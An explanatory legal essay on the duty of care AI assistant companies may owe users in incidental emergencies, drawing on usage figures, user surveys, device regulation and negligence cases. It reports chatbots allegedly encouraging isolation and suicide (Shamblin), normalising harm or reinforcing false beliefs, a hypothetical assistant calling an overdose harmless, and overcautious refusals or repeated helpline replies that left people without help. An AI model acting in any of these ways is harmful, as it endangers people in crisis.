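# The duty of care of general-purpose AI assistants in emergencies they were not sold to handle

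## The situation, and the legal terms needed to judge it

Companies offer general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for almost any task, but do not sell them as health or safety products. People use them for homework, code and letters, and occasionally an emergency comes up. For example, a student who has just received help with an essay might mention having taken too many tablets an hour ago. The assistant's answer may affect whether the student reaches a hospital in time.

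This is an incidental emergency: a risk of death or serious harm that comes up while someone uses an assistant for something else, or for nothing in particular. The legal question is whether the company behind the assistant owed the student a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone or, in some relationships, to protect them. Courts mostly have to answer it with rules they developed for doctors, manufacturers and bystanders. (Companion chatbots, which companies offer mainly for a social or emotional relationship, get into the same situations, but their makers invited the intimacy, and that changes some of the answers.)

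Those older rules do not treat all emergencies alike, so it helps to distinguish four kinds. In the first and most familiar, the user is in danger from an overdose, an illness or suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. In the second, the user endangers others, for example by planning to attack a former colleague. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* that it trains ChatGPT to draw a line when talk of violence turns into threats or practical planning. The third and fourth kinds are failures in the assistant's answer. In the third, the assistant gives wrong advice, such as that the student's dose is harmless and sleep will fix it. In the fourth, it withholds help by refusing to discuss the subject,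 or by repeating a helpline number to someone who wants to know how urgently to see a doctor.

A conversation can be of two kinds at once, because danger describes the person's situation, while wrong advice and withheld help describe the assistant's response. Lawyers call making someone's position worse misfeasance and failing to improve it nonfeasance, and courts are much readier to impose liability for misfeasance. The student can argue misfeasance if the assistant recommends sleep. If it carries on with the essay, the company will argue that it only failed to rescue a stranger, which the common law usually permits. The distinction is harder to apply to an assistant than to a passer-by who keeps walking, because the assistant always replies.

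### How often it happens

The main public estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). About 0.15% of weekly users have chats that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, conditions in which people may lose touch with reality or become dangerously over-energised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. At that size, the shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The two groups overlap to some extent, so adding them would count some people twice.

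These numbers are also uncertain. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, and explained that a detector for something so rare has to tolerate some false alarms to catch many real cases. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the people who discuss suicidal plans and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. If 1,500 of a million users are discussing such plans, the detector finds 1,350 of them and also flags 9,985 people who are not. Only about one flag in eight is right. At that rate, if a rule obliged a company to act on every flag, for instance by calling the police, most of its actions would be responses to false alarms.

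The estimate also has no category for chest pain, accidental overdoses or threats against other people. It measures how often people bring distress to ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT caused any of it.

No developer seems to have published a newer figure of the same sort. More recent disclosures count other things:

- OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data between January and June 2026. These are requests that OpenAI received, not threats that users made or reports that the company sent to police.
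- OpenAI's first report on teenagers, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), gives average use of under 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2% of teenage users going beyond three hours at a stretch. That is a measure of time, and a short conversation can still contain an emergency.

The estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that crisis talk is a foreseeable use of these assistants. In law, a use is foreseeable when a maker should expect people to use the product that way, whether or not the maker intended or advertised it. Developers already build for crisis talk. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and brings up a banner with sources of human help. A company that does this can hardly argue that it did not foresee such emergencies. It may still not have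 owed a duty, because foreseeability is normally necessary for a duty but often not enough.

### What people in crisis report

Two studies asked users directly. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collects written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to an AI system in a mental health crisis, defined as distress that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. The researchers recruited them in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a non-profit, and also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. About two thirds of the respondents had used ChatGPT. Only four described active suicidal thoughts at the time; quarrels, bereavements and worsening illness were more common. One respondent with a heart rate of 200 asked ChatGPT when to go to hospital, which is about the closest case in the study to an ordinary medical emergency.

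Roughly a third of respondents said they chose a chatbot because they had no professional or friend within reach at that moment, a third because they feared judgement, and a quarter because they did not want to burden anyone. The most common use was venting (44%). Afterwards, 60% took a step that clinicians would recommend: they used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, sought professional care or talked to someone they knew. Nearly 80% were satisfied. No respondent reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending it. One person became frustrated by the repeated recommendations, gave up and went to sleep.

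*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger and more seriously ill group. It first analysed 230 Reddit posts to learn how people describe this kind of use, then used the themes to design a survey of 202 US adults. All had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year, and about half had had suicidal thoughts in that time. Most (71%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%), while 31% cited cost. Another 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional; one respondent's husband had Alzheimer's and would have been left without a carer.

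Three quarters of respondents found the conversations helpful often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often. Yet 54% had experienced at least one of three worrying behaviours: the chatbot encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. This was true of 44% of those without active suicidal thoughts, 67% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric ward that year. Average satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of safety for the users most at risk. The survey cannot show that the chatbots made anyone worse, since people in greater distress may also start different conversations or remember them differently.

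Respondents valued warmth, coping plans and help organising their thoughts. Among the 98 people who answered a question about holding off from acting on suicidal or self-harm urges, help organising thoughts had the strongest link to holding off. Nearly all of the 89% who had encountered referrals to professional or crisis support approved of them, but Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between such referrals and contacting a professional. Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. Together with the helpline result from Ajmani and colleagues, this suggests that a phone number alone may be an inadequate response, though neither study could test whether a different response would have changed what people did.

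There is less agreement on how far an assistant should go. Respondents ranked six possible replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts, and the highest-ranked reply acknowledged the person and then gave standard crisis resources. They disagreed about connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. People with suicidal thoughts, whom a strict escalation rule would affect most, had a weaker preference for resources or a handover than people without such thoughts.

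Both studies have limits that matter for the law. They rely on respondents' memories, without transcripts, and could only include people who were still alive. They also don't quite describe the student with the essay, because all the respondents had used AI for support, a choice that Ajmani and colleagues stress was deliberate. The emergency was these users' reason for starting the conversation, though it was still outside what the company sold.

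### How a civil claim works

A person who is harmed, or their family if they die, can bring a civil claim, which is a private lawsuit, usually for money. The claimant has to show that the facts alleged are more likely true than not, a lower bar than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal trial. The usual claim is negligence, for which the claimant must prove all four elements: duty, breach, cause and damage.

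Suppose the assistant wrote that the student's dose was harmless, and the student went to bed and suffered lasting liver damage. To succeed in a negligence claim, the student must first establish that the company owed a duty of care. The student must then prove breach, which means that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Releasing the model without testing its answers about overdoses might qualify. A wrong answer does not prove breach by itself, because careful companies also make products that sometimes fail. The student must also prove that the breach caused the harm. The claim fails if the student would have gone to bed whatever the assistant wrote, or if treatment would have come too late anyway. The harm must also be of a kind that the carelessness made foreseeable. Finally, the student must have suffered damage that the law recognises. If the student had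 ignored the answer and gone straight to hospital, there would probably be no negligence claim, even though the answer was wrong.

In the United States a judge normally decides whether a duty exists, and a jury decides breach and cause. In England a judge almost always decides everything. Duty gets so much attention in American cases partly because a company that wins on that question never has to face a jury.

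Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove that the maker was careless. In the student's case, the defect might be a design that lets the assistant reassure people about overdoses, or the lack of a warning. The claimant must also persuade the court that an assistant is a product rather than a service or speech.

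Consumer protection law is about honesty and fairness in trade. It mainly compares what a company told its customers with what they got. Public authorities can often sue, not just customers. A claim may succeed even if nobody was physically hurt, but the remedy is often a refund, a penalty or an order to change a practice, not compensation for an injury. In a current dispute, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reported that testers received no parental alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, although OpenAI had promised notifications. OpenAI replied, according to 凤凰网, that the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work.

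Under all three kinds of claim, the defendant is a company rather than the model. US, English, Canadian and EU law do not treat an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot own money, owe a duty or pay damages. An employer can be liable for a careless employee because the employee owed a duty of care and breached it. A model cannot owe that duty, so a negligence claimant has to find fault in what people at a company did or failed to do, such as how they trained the model, what they tested, what they monitored and when they released it. The developer makes the model, and the deployer offers it to users under its own name or inside its own product. These may be different companies or the same one.

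### What an early ruling decides

Much of the case law on chatbots comes from an early stage of litigation, and readers can easily overestimate what it establishes. Before any evidence is presented, a defendant can file a motion to dismiss, arguing that they would not be liable even if every fact the claimant alleges were true. California state courts call this a demurrer, and the close equivalent in English and Canadian courts is an application to strike out a claim.

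The judge therefore assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they could support a legal claim. If the student's complaint alleges that the assistant called the dose harmless, the judge proceeds as if it had, though the chat log may later show otherwise. A refusal to dismiss means the claim is legally possible. It lets the student demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which can put heavy pressure on a company to settle. It does not establish that the company was careless or that the assistant caused any harm, and the company can still win on the evidence, either before or at trial.

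A dismissal may mean the judge held that no duty exists, which is a significant ruling, or only that the complaint left out a necessary fact, in which case the claimant often gets permission to amend it and try again. Judges frequently allow some claims and dismiss others, so a case that "survived" may have lost its negligence claim and continued on a consumer claim. Other courts may find a trial judge's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it; a decision on appeal carries more authority. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has coordinated a number of cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. Early rulings there could affect many claims at once, and if the parties then settle, no court will have determined what happened in the conversations.

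## Establish what the assistant was sold for and who answers for it

A company whose assistant mishandled an emergency will usually point out that it never sold the assistant for health. Under medical-device law, that may be a complete defence. It is a much weaker defence to a negligence or product liability claim, because those claims depend on the uses the company should have expected. Consumer protection claims depend on the impression the company gave its customers, which may differ from both the stated purpose and the expected uses.

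The usual mistake is to treat an assistant's marketing category as the answer to every question. A company does this when it argues that it owes no care because its assistant is not a medical device, and a claimant can do it by arguing that an assistant must be a medical device because so many people ask it about their health.

### Medical-device law and the maker's purpose

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress has excluded some software, such as programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease.

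The federal definition in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) refers to objective intent, which the FDA can infer from a product's advertising, its design and the circumstances of its distribution, so a company cannot settle its intention by declaring it. A company's knowledge that people use the product for an unadvertised purpose can also be evidence of intent. An exception covers devices that already have the FDA's authorisation or an exemption from review. A firm does not intend a new use for such a device merely because it knows that health professionals prescribe it for that use. A general-purpose assistant has no such authorisation or exemption, so its developer cannot rely on the exception.

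The FDA could therefore cite OpenAI's weekly figures on suicidal conversations as evidence of intended use. That would be an ambitious argument, since similar reasoning might turn a search engine into a medical device. In practice, commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview, MedTech Dive reported after the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026. The FDA thus does not review an assistant's answers about overdoses before release, and device law does not require the developer to report a death that may be connected with the assistant.

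The August paper, on generative AI in medical devices, ranks each function by how strongly it directs the user and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be. According to the consultancy blog Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. The student's question about the tablets would presumably rank high too. But the ranking does not determine whether a function is a device, a gap that Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls critically important for many developers. The FDA's own page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is for discussion only and changes no policy.

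British law ties the question more closely to the manufacturer's own words, defining a product's intended purpose as the use stated on its label, in its instructions and in its promotional material. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only toward general purposes and makes no medical claims. A model that a company adapts or promotes for medical use probably is one.

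A test based on intended purpose works better for a thermometer than for a language model. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on trials of medical AI products, found that products built on language models may start performing functions beyond their intended purpose without active guardrails. The general-purpose assistant is an extreme case because its maker intends it to be useful for almost anything.

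### What can change the purpose

A manufacturer's claims can make a product a medical device even if the software stays the same. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) compares two AI scribes, programs that summarise medical consultations. They have identical functions, but one is a medical device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". An advertisement inviting people to ask a general-purpose assistant about their symptoms would also bring that assistant closer to being a medical device.

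Health features such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI added in 2026, are harder to classify. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a product no longer counts as a wellness product if its interface or functions refer to specific diseases, give treatment guidance or prompt particular clinical action. A feature that discusses a user's medical history could easily do one of these things, and the company would then need another reason why the feature is not a device. Both regulators assess software function by function, so a regulated health feature would not automatically make the essay-writing assistant a device. But having the feature would make it harder for the company to tell a jury that it had not expected health questions.

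A company's statements about how people use its product could also be taken as evidence of a medical purpose. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement that it worked with 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Preparing for a dangerous use is different from inviting it, and a regulator that treated safety work as proof of a medical purpose would discourage that work. The MHRA accepts that misuse and unintended outputs do not in themselves create a new purpose.

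Yet MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* gives a counterexample, in which a company describes its app as a wellbeing product but family doctors and their colleagues regularly recommend it for moderate depression. The company must either treat the app as a medical device or, among other things, make sure people are not using it for a medical purpose. The developer of a general-purpose assistant could hardly guarantee that. It is also unclear how much medical use would be too much.

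### How far a disclaimer helps

A disclaimer such as "not medical advice" helps most when the rest of the product is consistent with it. The MHRA does not accept general disclaimers from a manufacturer that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. In one of its examples, a scribe that suggests diagnoses is a medical device despite an on-screen warning that the feature does not replace traditional methods of diagnosis. The agency also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk, after safer design and other protective measures. Similarly, according to Innolitics, the FDA's August paper holds that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer any less directive.

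In a negligence claim, a clear disclaimer may help the company argue that it warned users, or that this user should not have relied on the answer. The argument is weak if the student then read a confident statement that the dose was harmless. A disclaimer can also hurt the company, since a warning not to rely on the assistant in an emergency suggests that the company expected people to rely on it in one. In England, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence.

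### Foreseeable use and the customer's impression

A company that sells chairs for sitting on must still expect people to stand on them. Negligence and product liability law, including the EU's new product liability directive, take into account uses that a seller should expect, so a company that should have expected health questions can't defeat a claim just by saying it never sold its assistant for health.

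Survey evidence, like the developers' own figures and safeguards, suggests that companies should expect conversations about distress. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 UK adults for the charity Mental Health UK in late 2025, in which 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Two thirds of those users, or about a quarter of all respondents, had turned to a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated app. The survey is weaker evidence that companies should expect any particular emergency, such as an overdose.

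A claimant may need to say little about what an assistant was marketed for. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, which a family filed in California in November 2025, the complaint says that 23-year-old Zane Shamblin started using ChatGPT for help with homework. His parents allege that it encouraged him to withdraw from other people and, in a four-hour conversation before he died, encouraged his suicide. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes claims including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. None of these claims depends on OpenAI having sold ChatGPT as a health product.

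A company's liability under consumer law depends on how an ordinary customer would understand its words and presentation as a whole. A company that never mentions health gives customers little basis for a health-related complaint. But if a company promises reliable safeguards in a crisis, customers can hold it to that promise whether or not the assistant is a medical device.

### Practising without a licence

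US states forbid people to practise medicine or psychotherapy without a licence. Legislators mostly wrote these laws with human practitioners in mind, and it is unclear whether a company practises medicine when its software answers a question about medication. A chatbot that falsely claims to be a therapist is a much clearer case. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots make this claim, according to MedTech Dive.

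Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (August 2025), no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a broader summary, that the law "prohibits anyone from using AI to provide mental health and therapeutic decision-making", but those words are not in the Act. Whether the Act covers a general-purpose assistant depends on how it defines its terms.

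The Illinois law defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, and "improve" could cover a good deal of ordinary comfort. The ban on providing therapy is separate from the ban on advertising it, so a company might break the law without using the word "therapy". The exception for peer support covers only people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction. Mario Treto Jr., the head of the licensing department, also seems to have had more than specialised therapy apps in mind. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* quotes his objection to "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet", which fairly describes a general-purpose assistant.

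A developer would reply that it provides answers on any subject, not a service for improving mental health. It would also rely on the exception for self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy, although a court might doubt that a personal conversation is "material". The developer has the better argument about a single emergency, since telling the student to go to hospital is not therapy in any ordinary sense. Its argument is weaker if a user has discussed depression with the assistant every night for months.

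The Act has no exception for emergencies, but it does not require assistants to refuse to discuss suicide with people in Illinois. A nervous company might make its assistant refuse anyway, and that could leave someone without help.

The state enforces the Act, but private claimants may base other claims on licensing rules. In *Shamblin*, the parents allege that ChatGPT effectively practised psychotherapy without a licence, and they plead this as unfair competition under California law. McGuireWoods calls the theories in the case untested.

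### Developer and deployer

When the developer and the deployer are different companies, device law focuses on the company that makes the finished product. Covington reports that the FDA expects that company to evaluate the device as a whole, while the model's developer could choose to file information about the model with the agency. The two companies' purposes can also differ, so a start-up that turns a general-purpose model into a coach for people with depression may be making a medical device even though the developer is not. The start-up may then struggle to prove that the device is safe because, as the MHRA warned, the necessary documentation may not exist or someone else may hold it.

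Under negligence law, the developer and the deployer each answer for their own carelessness, and both can be liable for the same injury. In US product liability law, the maker of a component is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made that product defective. How this rule applies to a model will be disputed, because a harmful reply may come from the developer's training, the deployer's instructions or both. The companies can decide by contract which of them finally pays, but the contract does not bind an injured customer who was not a party to it.

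Suppose a furniture shop runs a customer-service bot on another company's model. A customer seeking a refund for a bed writes that the money no longer matters because they intend to kill themselves tonight. The bot replies that it can only help with orders.

Medical device law is unlikely to matter here, because neither company made a medical claim about its product. The customer was dealing with the shop, so a legal claim would normally start there. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. But that case was about fares and does not establish what a shop owes a suicidal customer.

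The next step is to find out why the bot replied as it did. If the shop had told it to refuse every subject except orders, and the model would otherwise have offered crisis support, that instruction is the first place to look for fault. If the shop had kept the developer's default settings, the question is how the developer trained and tested the model, though the shop may still have to explain why it never tried such a message before launch. Or the developer may have updated the model the previous week, so that it no longer gave a response the shop had tested. According to Covington, the FDA is asking device makers how they could detect and respond to such updates. The shop's responsibility would then depend largely on whether the developer gave notice and whether the shop could have kept the older version.

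The companies also differ in what they knew and what they could do. The developer probably knows far more than the shop about how people in crisis use its model. The shop may never have received such a message, but it may have the customer's name and address, and staff who could take over the conversation. Anyone judging the case needs the bot's instructions, the version of the model running that day, the contract between the companies and the full chat log.

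## Decide whether care was owed for what the assistant said

If the assistant tells the student that the dose is harmless, it gives the student a reason not to seek help. That is misfeasance, which puts the student in a fairly strong position. American and English law both start from the idea that people whose actions create a risk of physical injury must take reasonable care, so the company has to explain why its assistant's answers should be an exception. (A student who complains only that nobody called an ambulance needs a separate duty to act, which is much harder to establish.)

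Some answers do harm without containing a false statement. The assistant might advise the student to drink water and rest, and never mention the dose. Most people would take that to mean they didn't need a hospital. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), California's Supreme Court considered school districts that had written glowing references for an administrator and left out complaints of sexual misconduct against him. A pupil at his next school alleged that he had assaulted her. The court held that the districts had no duty to recommend him, but once they did, they owed her a duty not to mislead in a way that created a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury.

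The court drew on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. Under section 311, a person who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm to someone who reasonably relies on it. The rule covers doctors and other professionals, as well as people who give information while pursuing their own interests and should realise that someone's safety may depend on it. A company that offers a commercial assistant fits that description fairly well, though it can still dispute whether relying on the assistant was reasonable.

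### The Rowland factors

California law matters most here because claimants have filed most of the prominent suits against OpenAI there. In the state's leading case on duty, *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), James Rowland was a guest of Nancy Christian when he badly cut his hand on the cracked handle of her bathroom tap. Christian knew about the crack and had told her landlord, but she did not warn Rowland. Older law gave social guests few rights against their hosts. The court replaced it with a general duty of reasonable care and held that judges should make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them.

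To decide whether to make an exception, a judge weighs seven factors:

- how foreseeable the harm was;
- how certain it is that the claimant suffered injury;
- how closely the defendant's conduct was connected with the injury;
- how much moral blame the conduct deserves;
- whether a duty would help prevent future harm;
- how heavy the burden on the defendant would be, and what a duty would mean for the community;
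- whether insurance is available, at what cost, and how common it is.

Judges apply these factors to a category of conduct. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the court explained that judges decide whether a whole class of cases deserves an exemption from the duty of care and leave the details of the particular accident to the jury. A judge in the student's case would therefore ask something like whether companies should be free to take no care over what their assistants tell people who describe a medical emergency. That exemption sounds unattractive, so the company will prefer a broader description, such as liability for any inaccurate information that software provides.

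Foreseeability supports the student's claim. OpenAI publishes estimates of how often users discuss suicide, and developers train their models for such conversations. They can easily foresee that a person who reads that an overdose is harmless may stay at home. The student's liver damage also makes the injury certain, whereas a claim for distress alone would be weaker on that factor.

The connection between the answer and the injury is more debatable, because the student chose to go to bed. But people ask such questions to decide what to do, so the student's choice is a poor reason to call the connection remote when the answer encouraged it. The connection would be weaker if the student had asked about overdoses in general for an essay and taken the tablets a month later.

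Moral blame usually requires more than an ordinary mistake. California courts look at whether the defendant knew of the danger, profited from the activity and had more control over the risk than the victim. Only the developer has the test results. If the developer had seen the model reassure people about overdoses and released it anyway, this factor would count heavily against the developer. A developer that tested carefully and missed an unusual failure deserves much less blame.

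A duty would probably prevent some harm, because companies would have another reason to test answers about overdoses and chest pain. It could also cause harm, because the easiest way to avoid giving wrong medical advice is to give none, and roughly a third of the respondents in Ajmani and colleagues' study had turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else within reach. A court can reduce this problem by making clear that the duty is to take reasonable care and that "go to hospital now" is an acceptable answer.

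The company's best argument against owing a duty of care is the burden that duty would impose. A popular assistant answers far too many questions for anyone to check each reply, and a model that makes a mistake about pills may have given thousands of people sound advice for free. Courts can reject a duty on this ground even when harm is foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted that a worker could foreseeably catch Covid at work and infect a spouse, but refused to make employers liable to workers' households because the burden on businesses and the courts would be too great.

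The student is asking for much less. Reasonable care over emergency answers requires training and testing, which the company already does. It does not require the company to watch every conversation, identify users or call the police, so false alarms are hardly a problem. The company has a slightly stronger argument about insurance, because some American insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. But the largest developers can carry a good deal of risk themselves, and a small deployer is more likely to have real difficulty.

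On balance, the factors support a duty in cases like the student's. A cautious judge could limit it to people who describe an immediate danger to life or health, and leave open whether a company owes care over everything its assistant says about diet or vitamins. Other states use different tests, and some put more weight on the fear of unlimited liability.

### The mushroom book

The company's lawyers will almost certainly cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and used it to decide which wild mushrooms they could eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, alleging that the book's descriptions were wrong.

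The federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. It first held that strict product liability does not cover the ideas and expression in a book. It then rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. It also rejected a duty to warn readers, because a publisher could not give a useful warning about errors without first looking for them. The judges also worried that liability would inhibit free speech, which an AI company could raise as a separate defence.

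Like the student, Winter and Zheng relied on information about something they swallowed and suffered catastrophic liver damage. If such foreseeable and serious harm did not create a duty for the publisher, why should it create one for the company behind an assistant?

The publisher distributed another person's work, and the court did not decide whether a careless author would have owed a duty. An AI developer looks more like an author, because it trains the system that composes the answer and decides how confident that system should sound. That comparison is also imperfect, because no one at the company writes the sentence about the tablets or knows it exists.

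The court also accepted that a publisher could take on the burden of checking what it publishes. A company that tells the public it tests its assistant with doctors and trains it to handle emergencies has arguably done so. California's state courts, where the suits against OpenAI are, do not have to follow *Winter*, because it is a federal court's view of California law.

### Whether a personal answer is different

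A mushroom guide gives every reader the same description, but the student tells the assistant how many tablets were taken and how long ago, and gets an answer about those tablets. The assistant can also ask for any necessary fact that is missing. This makes it more reasonable for the student to rely on the answer. It also makes the duty easier to limit, because the company needs to take care over a recognisable kind of conversation, whereas Putnam would have had to check the facts in every book on its list.

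American law already draws a similar line between publishing and advising in investment regulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not need to register as an investment adviser as long as the advice remained impersonal. The decision interpreted a statute and created no duty of care, but it shows that judges can tell publishing from advising without much difficulty.

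*Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011) is a less helpful precedent for the student. Lauren Rosenberg asked Google Maps for a walking route in Utah, followed it along a road without pavements, and was hit by a car. The trial court held that Google owed her no duty. It treated Google much like a publisher, even though the route was a response to her own request. So a response to one person's query is not automatically personal advice.

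The assistant's answer can be more tailored to the user than the route was. Anyone who typed in the same two addresses would have got the same directions, and Google knew nothing about Rosenberg's fitness or eyesight. An assistant may take account of the user's age, symptoms and medication, including facts from conversations months earlier. A court should probably look at what the user disclosed and how far the answer used it. If the student asks what an overdose does to the liver and gets a general paragraph, *Winter* still has some force. It has much less if the assistant tells this student that it is safe to go to sleep after taking these tablets.

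### The English route

English lawyers would first ask whether the case resembles one in which the courts have already recognised a duty. Careless statements became an important category with *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), in which an advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a favourable report on one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it. The bank was not liable because it had given the report "without responsibility". Courts developed the restrictions on claims for negligent misstatement mainly for financial loss, and they are readier to find a duty where careless words cause physical injury.

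Jasper Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, applies two Supreme Court decisions from 2021 to chatbots. *Manchester Building Society v. Grant Thornton* set out six questions for a negligence claim, and *Khan v. Meadows* confirmed that they also apply to medical advice. The court first asks whether the law compensates this kind of harm, and second, which risks the defendant had a duty to guard against. It then asks whether the defendant breached that duty, whether the breach caused the loss, whether the loss is sufficiently connected with the subject of the duty, and whether some other reason, such as remoteness, prevents recovery. Wong expects the second question, on the scope of the duty, to be the hardest for chatbots.

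In *Khan v. Meadows*, the scope of a doctor's advice limited the damages. A woman consulted the doctor to find out whether she carried the haemophilia gene, and the doctor wrongly reassured her. Her son was born with both haemophilia and autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the haemophilia, but she recovered only the costs connected with that condition, because the consultation had concerned nothing else. If the student asks whether the dose is dangerous, liver damage is the risk the answer concerns. But if the student only wants help with the essay and mentions the tablets in passing, the company can argue that its assistant was advising on something else.

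How a company describes its product may affect the scope of its duty. Wong suggests that one could expect the service of a human secretary from a product marketed as an "intelligent assistant". Even this modest standard would help the student, because a sensible secretary who did not know which dose of a drug is toxic would not guess, and would tell the student to get medical help.

Wong expects judges to determine the scope of the duty by looking for the purpose of all the relevant representations. An ordinary user who asks a sincere question and gets a detailed answer should do reasonably well under that approach. Wong rejects two extreme alternatives. The first would look only at the contract and the warnings the provider displays, which would let a general disclaimer erase the duty even after the chatbot gave detailed advice. The second would count anything the chatbot can be made to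 say, including answers a user obtained by manipulation.

A further difficulty is that nobody at the company knows the student exists. In *Care for Chatbots*, a 2024 paper on English and Canadian law, Wills points out that the law assumes a person who reacts to someone else knows something about them, but a company can now react through a model to information that no human has read. Wills proposes redefining knowledge so that a company can owe a duty when its model gives individualised advice. Otherwise, automating the conversation would reduce a company's responsibility to users, which seems hard to defend. Wills would also base responsibility mainly on who understands how the system works and less on whose computers run it, so it would often fall on the developer.

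### The receptionist's answer

*Darnley v. Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) is probably the most useful English case for the student. Michael Darnley, who was 26, went to an emergency department with a head injury from an attack. The receptionist told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours, but a nurse would have examined him within about half an hour. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at his mother's home and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that he would have stayed if he had known the true waiting time, and that prompt treatment would have led to a nearly full recovery.

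The hospital trust won in the lower courts. In the Court of Appeal, the majority was reluctant to create a new form of liability for receptionists' statements and thought Darnley was responsible for leaving. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the trust had a duty not to give patients misleading information that could foreseeably injure them, whether or not the person giving it had medical training. Because the receptionist had no such training, she was not expected to diagnose anyone, but she had to take the care that a reasonably competent and well-informed receptionist would take.

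The receptionist's case is a good answer to a company that says its assistant is not a doctor, because she was not a doctor either. Her information seemed mundane, but it was harmful because it affected whether an injured man stayed for treatment. An assistant that gets the toxicology right can still be dangerous if it wrongly tells a user that treatment can wait until morning.

But Darnley was already a patient, and the court stressed that it was applying a long-established category of duty, the one hospitals owe to patients. The student has no such relationship with an AI company and must persuade a judge to extend the law by analogy. The extension seems reasonable when the assistant invites the question and gives a specific answer, but no English appeal court has made it.

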